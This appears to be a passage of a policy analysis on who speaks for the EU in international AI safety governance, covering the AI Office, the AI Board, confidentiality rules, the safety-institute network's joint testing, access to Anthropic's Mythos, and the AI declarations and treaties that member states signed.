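Other published staff numbers for the AI Office are higher than the 125 on the Commission's website. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen, in a parliamentary reply, put the total at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Forkast put the total at about 165 in August 2026. The figures may differ because they come from different dates, since *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported plans to hire 53 more people for the tasks that the Omnibus would bring.

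The safety unit's size matters more for international talks on frontier models, and estimates of it differ less. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people just before the enforcement powers began, slightly below Virkkunen's figure. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030, about four times the unit's present size.

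A team of 40 has to read developers' risk reports, prepare evaluations, follow up incidents and help national regulators. Foreign institutes will want to meet the same people because they understand the tests, but technical meetings abroad leave them less time to examine models in Brussels. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent specialists, but only in its preamble, and it leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

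### Could the AI Board speak instead?

The AI Board is made up of representatives from all 27 member states, who serve three-year terms that their governments can renew once. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, attends as an observer, as do Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The AI Office has no vote on the Board.

*Article 66*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Board two tasks that concern other countries. The Board may "contribute to effective cooperation" with foreign authorities and international organisations, and it may advise the Commission "in relation to international matters on AI". The first task at least allows it to meet foreign regulators. Neither allows it to negotiate or make commitments on anyone's behalf, and its opinions do not bind even the 27 national regulators.

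In practice, the Board's published documents mostly concern how to apply the Act within the EU. The one exception is a report it endorsed on AI standards work in international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The published summary of its November 2026 meeting mentions a review of AI capabilities and incidents, but no position for international talks. The Board met only four times in 2026, so a government that needed a European answer within days could not easily get one from it.

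On 18 November, the members endorsed a switch to an elected chair, which would make it easier for outsiders to know whom to contact. The current chair, Jean Carberry, comes from Ireland. If the chair had continued to rotate with the Council presidency, it would have passed to Lithuania in January 2027 and to Greece in July. The new rules will apply from the next meeting, which the European Commission expects in early March.

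An elected chair will have advantages in talks abroad. A two-year term is long enough to attend several rounds of the same talks and remember what the other side said in earlier ones. The other members will also have chosen the chair, presumably with some thought for ability, whereas a rotating chair gets the post because it is their country's turn for six months.

But an elected chair will usually lack the link to the Council that comes with the presidency. A chair from the presidency's government has colleagues running the Council's meetings at the same time, and can take a concern from the Board to the ministers who approve negotiating positions. An elected chair will also still have a job in a national administration and will rely on the AI Office to convene meetings and prepare the agenda. Novelli and colleagues use the term "double-tasked" for officials who work in a national ministry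 or agency while also taking part in EU networks. A foreign counterpart could reasonably wonder whether such a chair is speaking for the Board or for a national administration.

The chair of the AI Board could become a useful guide to how national regulators apply the Act. If Japan wanted to know how European authorities treat AI in recruitment, one well-informed person who knew the regulators in all 27 member states would be more helpful than a list of contacts. The chair would be much less useful on frontier models, because the Board doesn't routinely receive developers' confidential reports and has no power to act on them. The Board can advise on enforcing the rules for models, but the AI Office would usually know more and could do more. The chair could state the Union's position on either subject only if the Union had already agreed one and the institutions wanted the chair to present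 it.

### Sharing secrets with foreign regulators

Confidentiality rules limit how regulators can share risk reports or incident files with their foreign counterparts. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security interests. The fifth paragraph of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if they have concluded confidentiality arrangements with them that guarantee adequate protection. The exchange must also be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements.

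The paragraph names the Commission and the member states, so the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can use the exception, but the Board can't. This could also leave Europe with many separate arrangements. For example, the Commission could have one with a Canadian regulator for models, while Spain and Poland each had their own for products. The governments could avoid this by agreeing a single text with Canada, since the paragraph also allows multilateral arrangements.

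Article 78 does not specify how the Commission should conclude such an arrangement. A foreign regulator would be unlikely to share a developer's secrets on a mere statement of intent, and the developer would want a guarantee it could enforce. But a binding guarantee would make the arrangement much like the 1991 competition agreement with the United States, which failed in court because the Council had not concluded it. The Commission could reply that an EU law now expressly provides for these arrangements. That is a better argument than it had in 1991, but the paragraph only permits the exchange of information under arrangements that the Commission and member states "have concluded". It does not expressly exempt the Commission from the treaty procedure, so going to the Council is safer.

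The exception's limit to "regulatory authorities" may cause more trouble in AI safety than its procedure. Most of the institutes the AI Office would want to work with, including Britain's, are not regulators. Read literally, the exception would let the Commission share a confidential risk report with a foreign regulator but not with an institute, even if the institute has tested dozens of frontier models and the regulator none. A court might read the phrase more broadly. Until one does, the AI Office can discuss its methods with an institute, share results that reveal no secrets, or ask the developer for permission. Article 78(4) also preserves existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, which may help in an emergency.

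The third paragraph requires anyone disclosing confidential information to first consult the authority that provided it, such as a national regulator. The long sentence leaves it unclear whether this applies in every case or only to sensitive systems used by police, border, immigration and asylum authorities. Either way, because the paragraph requires only consultation, a national regulator could object to disclosure but not formally veto it. If the AI Office overrode such objections, though, it could expect to receive less information in future.

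### Three questions from Tokyo

Suppose Japan's government has questions about a frontier model, a hiring tool and a military system, all in use in Europe.

Tokyo first asks about an American developer's risk report, in which the company concludes that its newest model can help with serious cyberattacks but that its safeguards are good enough. Once the model is on the European market, the AI Office is the body to ask, because it can demand the evidence behind that conclusion and test the model itself. The Office can tell Tokyo how it assesses such reports and what it has said about them in public. To share the report's confidential parts, it would need either an arrangement under Article 78 with a Japanese regulator or the developer's permission. If Tokyo wanted a joint statement that the model was too dangerous to release, the decision would move from the AI Office to the Commission and,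 after the Swiss judgment, very probably to the Council.

Other European bodies may also have information about the same model. A national regulator investigating a high-risk product can ask the AI Office about the model inside it, and the AI Office must provide whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. The developer may have given ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, as Anthropic offered to do with Mythos in 2026. Intelligence services may have run their own tests. None of these bodies can speak for the Commission about its supervision of the developer, and the intelligence services may not want to speak at all.

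Japanese officials next ask about a tool that ranks job applicants and seems to mark down older ones. To know which regulator to write to, they first have to find out who owns the tool, who built it and whose model it uses. If a Dutch software company built it on an American developer's model, the Dutch regulator would normally take the lead in supervising the company, while regulators elsewhere would deal with employers using the tool in their own countries. If the American developer built the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but national regulators would still supervise the employers. The AI Office would also take the case if the tool were part of a very large online platform, such as a big professional networking site.

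A regulator may also have little to report under the AI Act for now, because the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Data protection and employment equality authorities can already act under other laws, so there are even more bodies Tokyo could contact. The Board's chair could help to find the right authority but couldn't answer on its behalf.

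Lastly, Tokyo asks how a member state's army checks the AI that selects targets for its drones. No body under the AI Act can answer, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. That state's defence ministry would have to reply. If Tokyo wanted to discuss common rules for such weapons, the High Representative could present a Union position, provided the member states had agreed on one.

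The word "exclusively" leaves the AI Office a small role in the third case. If the drone software relies on a general-purpose model that its developer also sells to European businesses, the AI Office still supervises the model, though not the weapon. The AI Office could discuss the developer's general safety measures with Japan in the usual way. It could not say how the army had modified the model, what instructions the drone received or whether a soldier had to approve each strike, and the AI Act would not require the army to tell it.

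## Who represents Europe among the AI safety institutes?

Two European teams belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, one from the Commission's AI Office and one from France. The other 26 EU member states have no seat of their own.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network began at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU agreed to link publicly backed institutes like the one Britain had founded the year before, according to Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. France, Germany and Italy signed alongside the EU.

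The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) names ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had, but they were not founding members.

The mission statement doesn't explain why these members were chosen, but its wording gives a clue. It describes them as "technical organisations" and admits both AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices". The second category suited the AI Office, which is a regulator, and France, which did not open its own institute until ten weeks later. The San Francisco meeting was also preparing work for the next AI summit, which France would host in Paris in February 2025, so leaving France out would have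 been awkward. Germany and Italy had no national institute and were not hosting the summit.

EU law allowed both France and the EU to join the Network. It makes no binding agreements, and member states keep much of their freedom in research, so France did not need the Commission's permission.

The founding text lists "the European Commission" as a member, but later lists use "the European Union", as in the UK government's press release of December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The change may just be a drafter's habit, but the Union might be expected to care, since it negotiated for months over the first line of its statements at the United Nations. If the AI Office represents the Union, it also represents France, which takes part separately and speaks for itself.

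### How the Network decides

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network took its present name, which omits the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the same ten members as in 2024, so France is still the only EU country among them. A government can found an institute without joining the Network, so the list is not a complete count of Europe's public testers.

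The mission statement contains no voting rule, and it qualifies most of its plans with "as appropriate". In practice, the members publish what they agree on and list the rest as open questions. After San Diego, they named eight areas of consensus, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and should report how uncertain their results are. Five questions stayed open, including how much a tester should reveal about a model's dangerous abilities.

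Individual members then took up some of these questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada about what to disclose, and France about what to do first when money and staff are short. The French paper advises testers to work out which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. In 2026 the Network also completed its first best-practice guidance for independent evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and getting a model to show its full ability.

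Without votes, a second European seat adds no formal weight, but it does add a second team that can comment on drafts, write papers and get to know the British coordinators. The two teams could also contradict each other, and the Network has no procedure for deciding which one represents Europe. This has probably mattered little so far, because testers who disagree about a benchmark can run it both ways.

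### What the AI Office has contributed

The AI Office was prominent at the start, when it worked with Britain to coordinate a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, which the members endorsed in San Francisco. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) lists six qualities that a risk assessment should have under the statement: actionable insights, transparency, comprehensive scope, involvement of many stakeholders, repeated revision and reproducibility. None of these sets the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, which governments would find much harder to agree on. The statement is therefore close to the technical exchange that the Commission can probably approve by itself.

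The AI Office's largest published contribution to the Network is its part in the third joint testing exercise. Members had tried out joint testing in San Francisco and again in Paris in February 2025. The third round, whose first results appeared in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI models that plan, use software tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results and describes the round as the largest exercise the members had run.

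Britain led the part on cyberattacks. Teams from the British institute, the AI Office and Australia ran the tests. They used two openly available models and two public benchmarks, one with 40 professional-level tasks and the other with 79 tasks. In a typical task, the agent has to exploit a weakness planted in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The teams first ran a common baseline with ten attempts at each task, to check that their set-ups matched. They then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score.

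Most of the settings had little effect, and rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt the performance of one of the two models, but the report identifies one model in its detailed results and the other in its closing summary.

The most instructive result concerned the limit on how much text an agent may process before the testers stop it, which was 2.5 million tokens, or word fragments. When the teams doubled the limit, one model solved almost no additional tasks, even though it had hit the original limit on about 81 percent of the harder tasks it failed. It had been repeating itself without making progress. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate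 what the models could do.

These details matter more to the AI Office than to most other members. If it ever uses a test like this to justify ordering a developer to reduce a risk, the developer's lawyers will ask about every setting. A badly chosen limit would do less harm to an institute that only publishes its findings.

France worked on the other part, led by Singapore, which dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The members gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a request to post tweets from a file in which one tweet included a password. The larger model behaved safely in about 46 percent of cases on average and the smaller one in about 23 percent. The members also tried using AI models as graders, but their grades differed from those of human graders on 15 to 41 percent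 of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

The French team supplied one of the datasets, checked the French results and tested a different set of instructions for the AI graders. The smaller model was safer in French than in English, passing 35 percent of the tasks in French and 24 percent in English. The team also warned against relying on a single overall pass rate, because refusing a criminal request and completing a harmless one are different kinds of success. Seah and colleagues make the same point in the joint findings.

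The exercise tested the agents in only two of the Union's 24 official languages, English and French. Each institute contributed the languages its own staff could check, so coverage of European languages depended on which member states had a seat. The AI Office could draw on speakers of all 24 languages within the Commission, so it would be an obvious choice to fill this gap in a later round.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) credits Britain, Singapore and Japan with leading the exercise, rather than either European team. But the AI Office was one of only three members to run the cyber tests, which is good evidence that its staff can do the work. It is weaker evidence that others would trust them with secrets, because anyone can download the models they tested.

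Members can also work in smaller groups. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how Singapore and South Korea followed up the leak tests without the other members, each building its own test environment to see whether the findings would hold in both. France or the AI Office could do the same with either country.

### France's institute and its security ministry connections

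The French institute is called INESIA, the French acronym for the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, inaugurated it on 31 January 2025. In *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the French government called it a first in Europe. That is true only if Europe means the EU, since Britain's institute was more than a year older.

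INESIA brings together four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team of experts on digital regulation. LNE (2025) reports that it has done more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in areas such as language, images and robotics. It says INESIA's three tasks are to evaluate how reliable models are, make advanced models secure and support regulation.

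Two French government bodies jointly direct INESIA: the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works under the prime minister, as Indiplomacy reports. The secretariat also oversees ANSSI, and the French Sénat puts the secretariat's 2026 funding at 318 million euros. That money pays for much more than AI, but it gives an idea of the size of the organisation behind INESIA.

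The security connection gives France access that the AI Office lacks. Suppose British testers discover that a new model can break into the control systems of a particular make of power station. They would want to warn the countries that use those stations, quickly and in secret. In France they could tell INESIA, whose parent body already handles classified information and whose member ANSSI defends such systems. The French could reply with what their services know about attackers who might use the model. The AI Office could not offer that exchange, because member states control their own national security and have no general duty to share intelligence with the Commission.

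INESIA can also test AI systems intended for the French army, while the AI Act excludes such systems from the AI Office's work. Like other institutes, INESIA can't fine developers. But because it also supports regulation, developers may be less open with it, since they could reasonably wonder whether its engineers will share their test results with regulators.

INESIA, however, has no power of its own under the AI Act to make an American company give it access to a model, and it can speak only for France. If it learned about the power stations in confidence, Poland or Portugal would hear of the danger only if their own services found out or the British agreed to share the information.

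### Europe's wait for Mythos

In 2026, access to the most capable models became a practical test of Europe's position. In April, Anthropic presented Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and judged it too dangerous to release to the public. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company limited the preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government. In June, Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5, to approved partners and a related model, Fable 5, to everyone.

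Europeans soon lost access to two of Anthropic's most powerful models. On 12 June the company announced that it had suspended access after the US Department of Commerce, citing national security, issued an order covering all foreign nationals. The Commission replied that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

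Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version. In late June, the US authorities let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026). Foreign users had to wait longer.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first approved partners. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had promised the access in June, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), so the American order may have interrupted a nearly completed deal. By September there was already a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which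 ENISA did not have.

The spokesman was talking only about ENISA. He did not mention Britain or give a date for the AI Office, INESIA or any other national body, and a security agency with a private arrangement would have little reason to announce it. ENISA was therefore three months behind Anthropic's chosen partners, but his statement does not establish how far the EU was behind Britain's institute.

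ENISA, the agency testing the model, is separate from the AI Office and doesn't enforce the AI Act's rules on models. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents the access as an application of Article 55 of the Act, but that article sets out what developers must do and gives ENISA no right to examine anything. The spokesman referred to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which sounds like a voluntary arrangement.

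The AI Office used its legal powers to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at outside organisations. It had first found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A company can answer such a request in writing without giving anyone access to the model.

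### Would a single European counterpart have got more?

A single European body might have secured the model in April or May, before Washington stepped in. Anthropic had reason to be careful about who received a model that finds security flaws, and one body with secure premises, vetted staff and authority to sign would have been easier to approve than several offices with different powers. An agreement with that body could also have included a promise of later versions, so ENISA would not have had to start again with 5.1.

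The Union's divided institutions cannot by themselves explain why Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to give ENISA access. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it got Mythos 5, and the Union had the same divided institutions in both cases. Anthropic's stricter release policy and the American order seem to explain more of the delay.

The division may even have helped, because a company can give a model to ENISA, whose job is to protect networks, without giving it directly to the AI Office, which may later fine the company. A single European counterpart that combined testing, enforcement and intelligence would know more, but developers might be less willing to share models with it unless the law forced them to. For most of the wait no law did, because the AI Office could not compel anyone to provide access to a model before 2 August 2026. It is also debatable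 whether a model that only selected partners can use is on the European market.

Neither side has published the facts needed to settle the matter: when each European body first asked for Mythos, what security conditions Anthropic set, and which of them the Europeans were slow to meet. The British institute's terms would also help, since Britain has a single, well-known body. Early access to the preview on good terms would support the case for one European body, though the institute's skill and close ties to American agencies could explain it just as well.

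The June order distinguished between Americans and foreigners, so it treated British and French testers alike. A single European representative might have complained sooner or found the right official in Washington faster, but the Commission protested within two days. The Commission had little to threaten with, because the AI Office's most drastic power over a developer is to take its model off the European market, and the American government had just done that.

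## Who has negotiated and signed for Europe on AI?

The EU has signed one treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, and no member state signed alongside it. The signatories of the political declarations vary. All 27 member governments signed one declaration together with the EU, while only three signed another. In November 2026, three governments signed a text on frontier models without any EU institution.

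### How the Union came to sign a treaty

The Council of Europe works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and every EU member state belongs to it. In 2022 it set up a committee to draft a convention on AI, and each EU government could send its own delegation. That August the Commission asked the Council of the EU for a mandate to negotiate for the Union, and received it in November.

The Commission relied on the ERTA rule, although the common rules that the treaty might affect were still only a proposal, the AI Act. But the Court of Justice had accepted in a 2006 opinion on another convention that the ERTA test may take account of how EU law will foreseeably develop, and the draft treaty and the draft Act overlapped heavily. Both dealt with assessing risks, overseeing AI systems and telling people when they are dealing with one. The final texts also use nearly the same definition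 of an AI system, which both take from the OECD. If 27 delegations had negotiated separately in Strasbourg, some might have accepted duties that contradicted what their own ministers were agreeing in Brussels.

When the Council authorised the signature in late August 2024, the Act had been in force for four weeks, so the argument no longer depended on a forecast. A government could still have objected that the convention covers more than the Act does. For example, it requires parties to protect democratic processes and provide remedies for human rights violations, and much of that work falls to national courts and legislatures. On that view, a mixed agreement would have been the natural form. Signing as the Union alone avoided the need for 27 national ratifications.

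The negotiators' hardest dispute was over private companies. The United States, which took part although it isn't a member of the Council of Europe, wanted a treaty mainly about governments' own use of AI. The Commission wanted it to cover companies as well, as the AI Act does. The compromise applies the treaty fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the treaty's own rules to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". This was less than the Commission had asked for, but it could accept the compromise fairly easily because the AI Act already binds companies in Europe.

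The convention doesn't require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided that they respect international law and their own democratic institutions, and it leaves out national defence. Human rights groups criticised these gaps, but they made the competence argument much simpler for the Union. The AI Act excludes national security, so the ERTA rule could hardly have given the Union exclusive power over a chapter on intelligence agencies. The governments would have insisted on negotiating such a chapter themselves.

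Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI for the Union in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Nine countries also signed that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. The signature did not yet bind the Union, and in June 2025 the Commission proposed that the Council of the EU conclude the convention. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, and it did not yet have enough when the Commission made its proposal.

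Member states could attend the convention's drafting committee and influence the Commission through the Council of the EU's working groups in Brussels. Unlike the Union, they also had votes in the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which adopted the finished text in May 2024. But on matters that the AI Act covers, they could not pursue a rival text or take on separate treaty obligations. They remained free to make agreements with other countries about the AI their armed forces and intelligence services use. Once the Union concludes the convention, all 27 member states will be bound by it under EU law, even though none of them has signed it.

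### Who signs the declarations?

Governments have rarely treated political declarations as needing this procedure. The first major one came from the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In it, the EU and 28 countries, six of them EU member states, recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Six months later in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a shorter declaration that linked safety with innovation and inclusion. The next day, ministers from a larger group, including the Netherlands and Spain, issued their own statement.

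The EU and all 27 member states signed the statement from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, giving it the most complete list of European signatories. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, but both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which drew more than 80 endorsements. The Paris and New Delhi texts are much broader than the Bletchley declaration and concentrate on access to AI and its benefits, which makes them easier to sign and less informative about safety.

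G7 leaders publish texts in the name of the whole group, without a list of signatures. The presidents of the Commission and the European Council take part alongside the leaders of France, Germany and Italy. The group's main AI text is the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that it agreed in October 2023 through its Hiroshima process. The Paris text of November 2026 lists the G7's June 2026 meeting in Evian, where von der Leyen spoke about access to American models, as part of the groundwork.

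| Text | For the Union | EU member states in their own name |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | European Union | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain |
| G7 Hiroshima texts, 2023, and later G7 statements | EU takes part as a non-state member | France, Germany, Italy |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | European Union | France, Germany, Italy |
| Council of Europe convention (binding), September 2024 | European Union | None |
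| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | European Union | All 27 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | European Union | Many, including France and Germany |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026, first signatories | President of the Commission | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026, list of 10 November | None | Finland, France, Netherlands |

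The differences up to early 2026 mostly reflect the hosts' guest lists and have little to do with EU law. Britain invited six member states to sign at Bletchley, and Korea's leaders' session was for a small group of mostly G7 countries. Poland's absence from both texts is therefore not evidence of its views. The EU's signature was the uninvited member states' only visible connection to the declaration.

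The two lists from autumn 2026 are harder to explain this way, because any government could join either text.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, which is not in the EU, started the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They released it on 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. In November, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne credited the two leaders with the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

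The text is barely a page long. It calls for testing before release, shared incident reports, and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments and "regional organisations", a phrase that fits the EU, to coordinate standards. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

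The first list, on the Finnish president's website, has 22 names. Besides von der Leyen, it includes 21 leaders from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc counts 21 countries, which may include Finland twice. The text stayed open to leaders of other countries, so the September list shows only who was ready to sign at once, and support may have grown later.

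The 19 member states that did not sign it were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. They include three of the Union's five most populous countries. Sweden was the only Nordic state that did not sign. Among non-EU countries, Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India as absent but does not say why.

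France's absence seems to have more to do with timing and ownership than principle. Its own meeting on frontier AI was seven weeks away, and the declaration from that meeting cites the Call with approval. But France may also have disliked some of the Call's content, since the Paris declaration includes neither mandatory testing before release nor a possible new international institution. For smaller member states, the explanation may be simpler. A government with few AI specialists may need more than a few days to decide whether it wants a new world body, and a late endorsement attracts much less attention than a place on the first list.

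Von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. Five days earlier, she had told EU lawmakers she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how to support the industry's efforts "to pace the frontier", and had called for international cooperation on testing models (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). The Call was therefore close to what she was already saying in public.

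It is less certain whether she could sign it without the Council's approval. If her signature committed the Union, the Swiss judgment would have required the Council to approve the finished text first. In her defence, the Call mostly urges others to act, spends no money and sets no deadline, and she did not sign "for the European Union". The Council's lawyers would probably answer that proposing an international institution with powers of verification is a policy choice for the Union, whatever title she signed under. A court case was never likely, because several governments that might have complained had also signed the Call.

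### The Paris Call

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron's government published a second, longer and more detailed text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration. It is a different document from the statement of the February 2025 Paris summit.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. It notes that the declaration is open to new endorsements "and is being updated". The list that Government.nl published the next day includes the same six governments plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes the Commission or any other EU institution.

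Canada's list also includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil society signatories, all missing from the Dutch list. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. So are the German company Black Forest Labs and the Italian company Domyn, although neither Germany nor Italy signed. Google and Meta are on neither list.

Even the wording was not settled. The Élysée and Dutch versions call for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian page leaves out verification. The word could easily have been lost in translation or in a late draft, but verification means checking whether others keep their promises, and governments that care about arms control would notice whether it is there. When the Union prepares a treaty, its lawyers and translators check the final text before anyone signs, whereas a declaration that gains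 signatories overnight has no such safeguard.

Finland and the Netherlands are the only EU member states that signed both the Paris Call and the September text. Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Latvia and Spain signed only the Paris Call, and France signed only the September text. The other 18 member states signed neither. Different hosts assembled the two lists in a hurry, so the lists are weak evidence of any disagreement between signatories. But a foreign diplomat who had only these documents might conclude that Germany and France disagreed about AI safety, and would find nothing in them to correct that impression.

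Several of the Paris promises concern work that EU law has given to the Commission. For example, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". That phrase makes sense in Europe for a tool that ranks job applicants, but for a frontier model it describes Japan or Canada better than the Netherlands, because the AI Office, not a Dutch regulator, enforces the rules for such models. The Dutch government can promise to support those standards and to argue for better ones in Brussels, but it can't enforce them against a developer on its own.

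The same difficulty affects information sharing. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. France has an institute that can contribute, but Finland and the Netherlands have no seats of their own in the Network. The AI Office can compel developers to provide evidence but made no such commitment, so the most useful European data may come from a body outside the arrangement.

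Another promise is that governments and companies will align how they classify serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, and share information about them in time to limit the damage. Developers of the most capable models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If France, the Netherlands and Finland agreed on a different classification with Japan and the UK, a developer might have to describe the same event in two ways. The text is meant to prevent this by building on existing reporting arrangements, but the institution that runs the relevant European arrangement hadn't signed.

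The Paris Call asks for some things that the Union has already begun. It promises confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the AI Office has run one since 2025. It also asks governments to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. New EU product liability rules, which expressly cover software, apply from 9 December 2026. The Commission could probably have accepted much of the Paris Call without changing anything within the EU, so it is unlikely to have stayed out because it deeply objected to the substance.

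The procedure offers a better explanation, though neither the Commission nor France has confirmed it. A text with commitments about evaluation, liability and incident reports resembles the memorandum in the Swiss case much more than a one-page appeal does. The Commission would have needed the Council to look at the final wording before it could safely sign for the Union, and the wording was apparently still changing on the day. National leaders, however, could sign that afternoon because the declaration binds nobody.

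### What European leaders have said about a global pact

Four days after the Paris Call, EU leaders met in Dublin. António Costa, the president of the European Council, had made AI the subject of the meeting (Costa, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026), he wanted them to discuss how the EU could become more competitive in AI and how it could "contribute to international cooperation on AI governance".

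The meeting, which Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) describes as the leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI, focused mostly on competitiveness. Von der Leyen spoke of seven planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, and about 30 billion euros to build them. Macron called for more investment and faster decisions. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said that the leaders would return to the subject in February 2027. Xinhua's account does not mention any agreement on the content of a global pact or on who would negotiate one, and informal meetings like this don't adopt formal conclusions.

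The leaders had no AI negotiations to send a delegation to, but at the same meeting they chose a team for talks on ending the war in Ukraine. Costa announced that the EU institutions would represent Europe together with Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland, and said that Europe must speak with "one clear and united voice". The leaders can evidently set up a joint delegation quickly, even one that includes a non-member, when they think talks are about to matter.

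The clearest appeal for a pact came from Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister responsible for science and technology. He spoke to the country's news agency on 1 December as he arrived in Brussels for a meeting of telecoms ministers. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site 444, he said the EU should act as one and initiate an international agreement on the safe development and use of AI. He said studies, ministerial declarations and companies' voluntary commitments were no longer enough.

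Hungary had published an informal discussion paper in October proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of experts from the EU. According to 444, the team could join in while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work. This goes well beyond the AI Office's powers, since the AI Act largely exempts development before a model reaches the market. The Union could change its own law, but it could not by itself send experts into a laboratory in San Francisco. The plan would therefore need the American government's agreement or the companies' consent, and Tanács doesn't think the companies' consent is enough.

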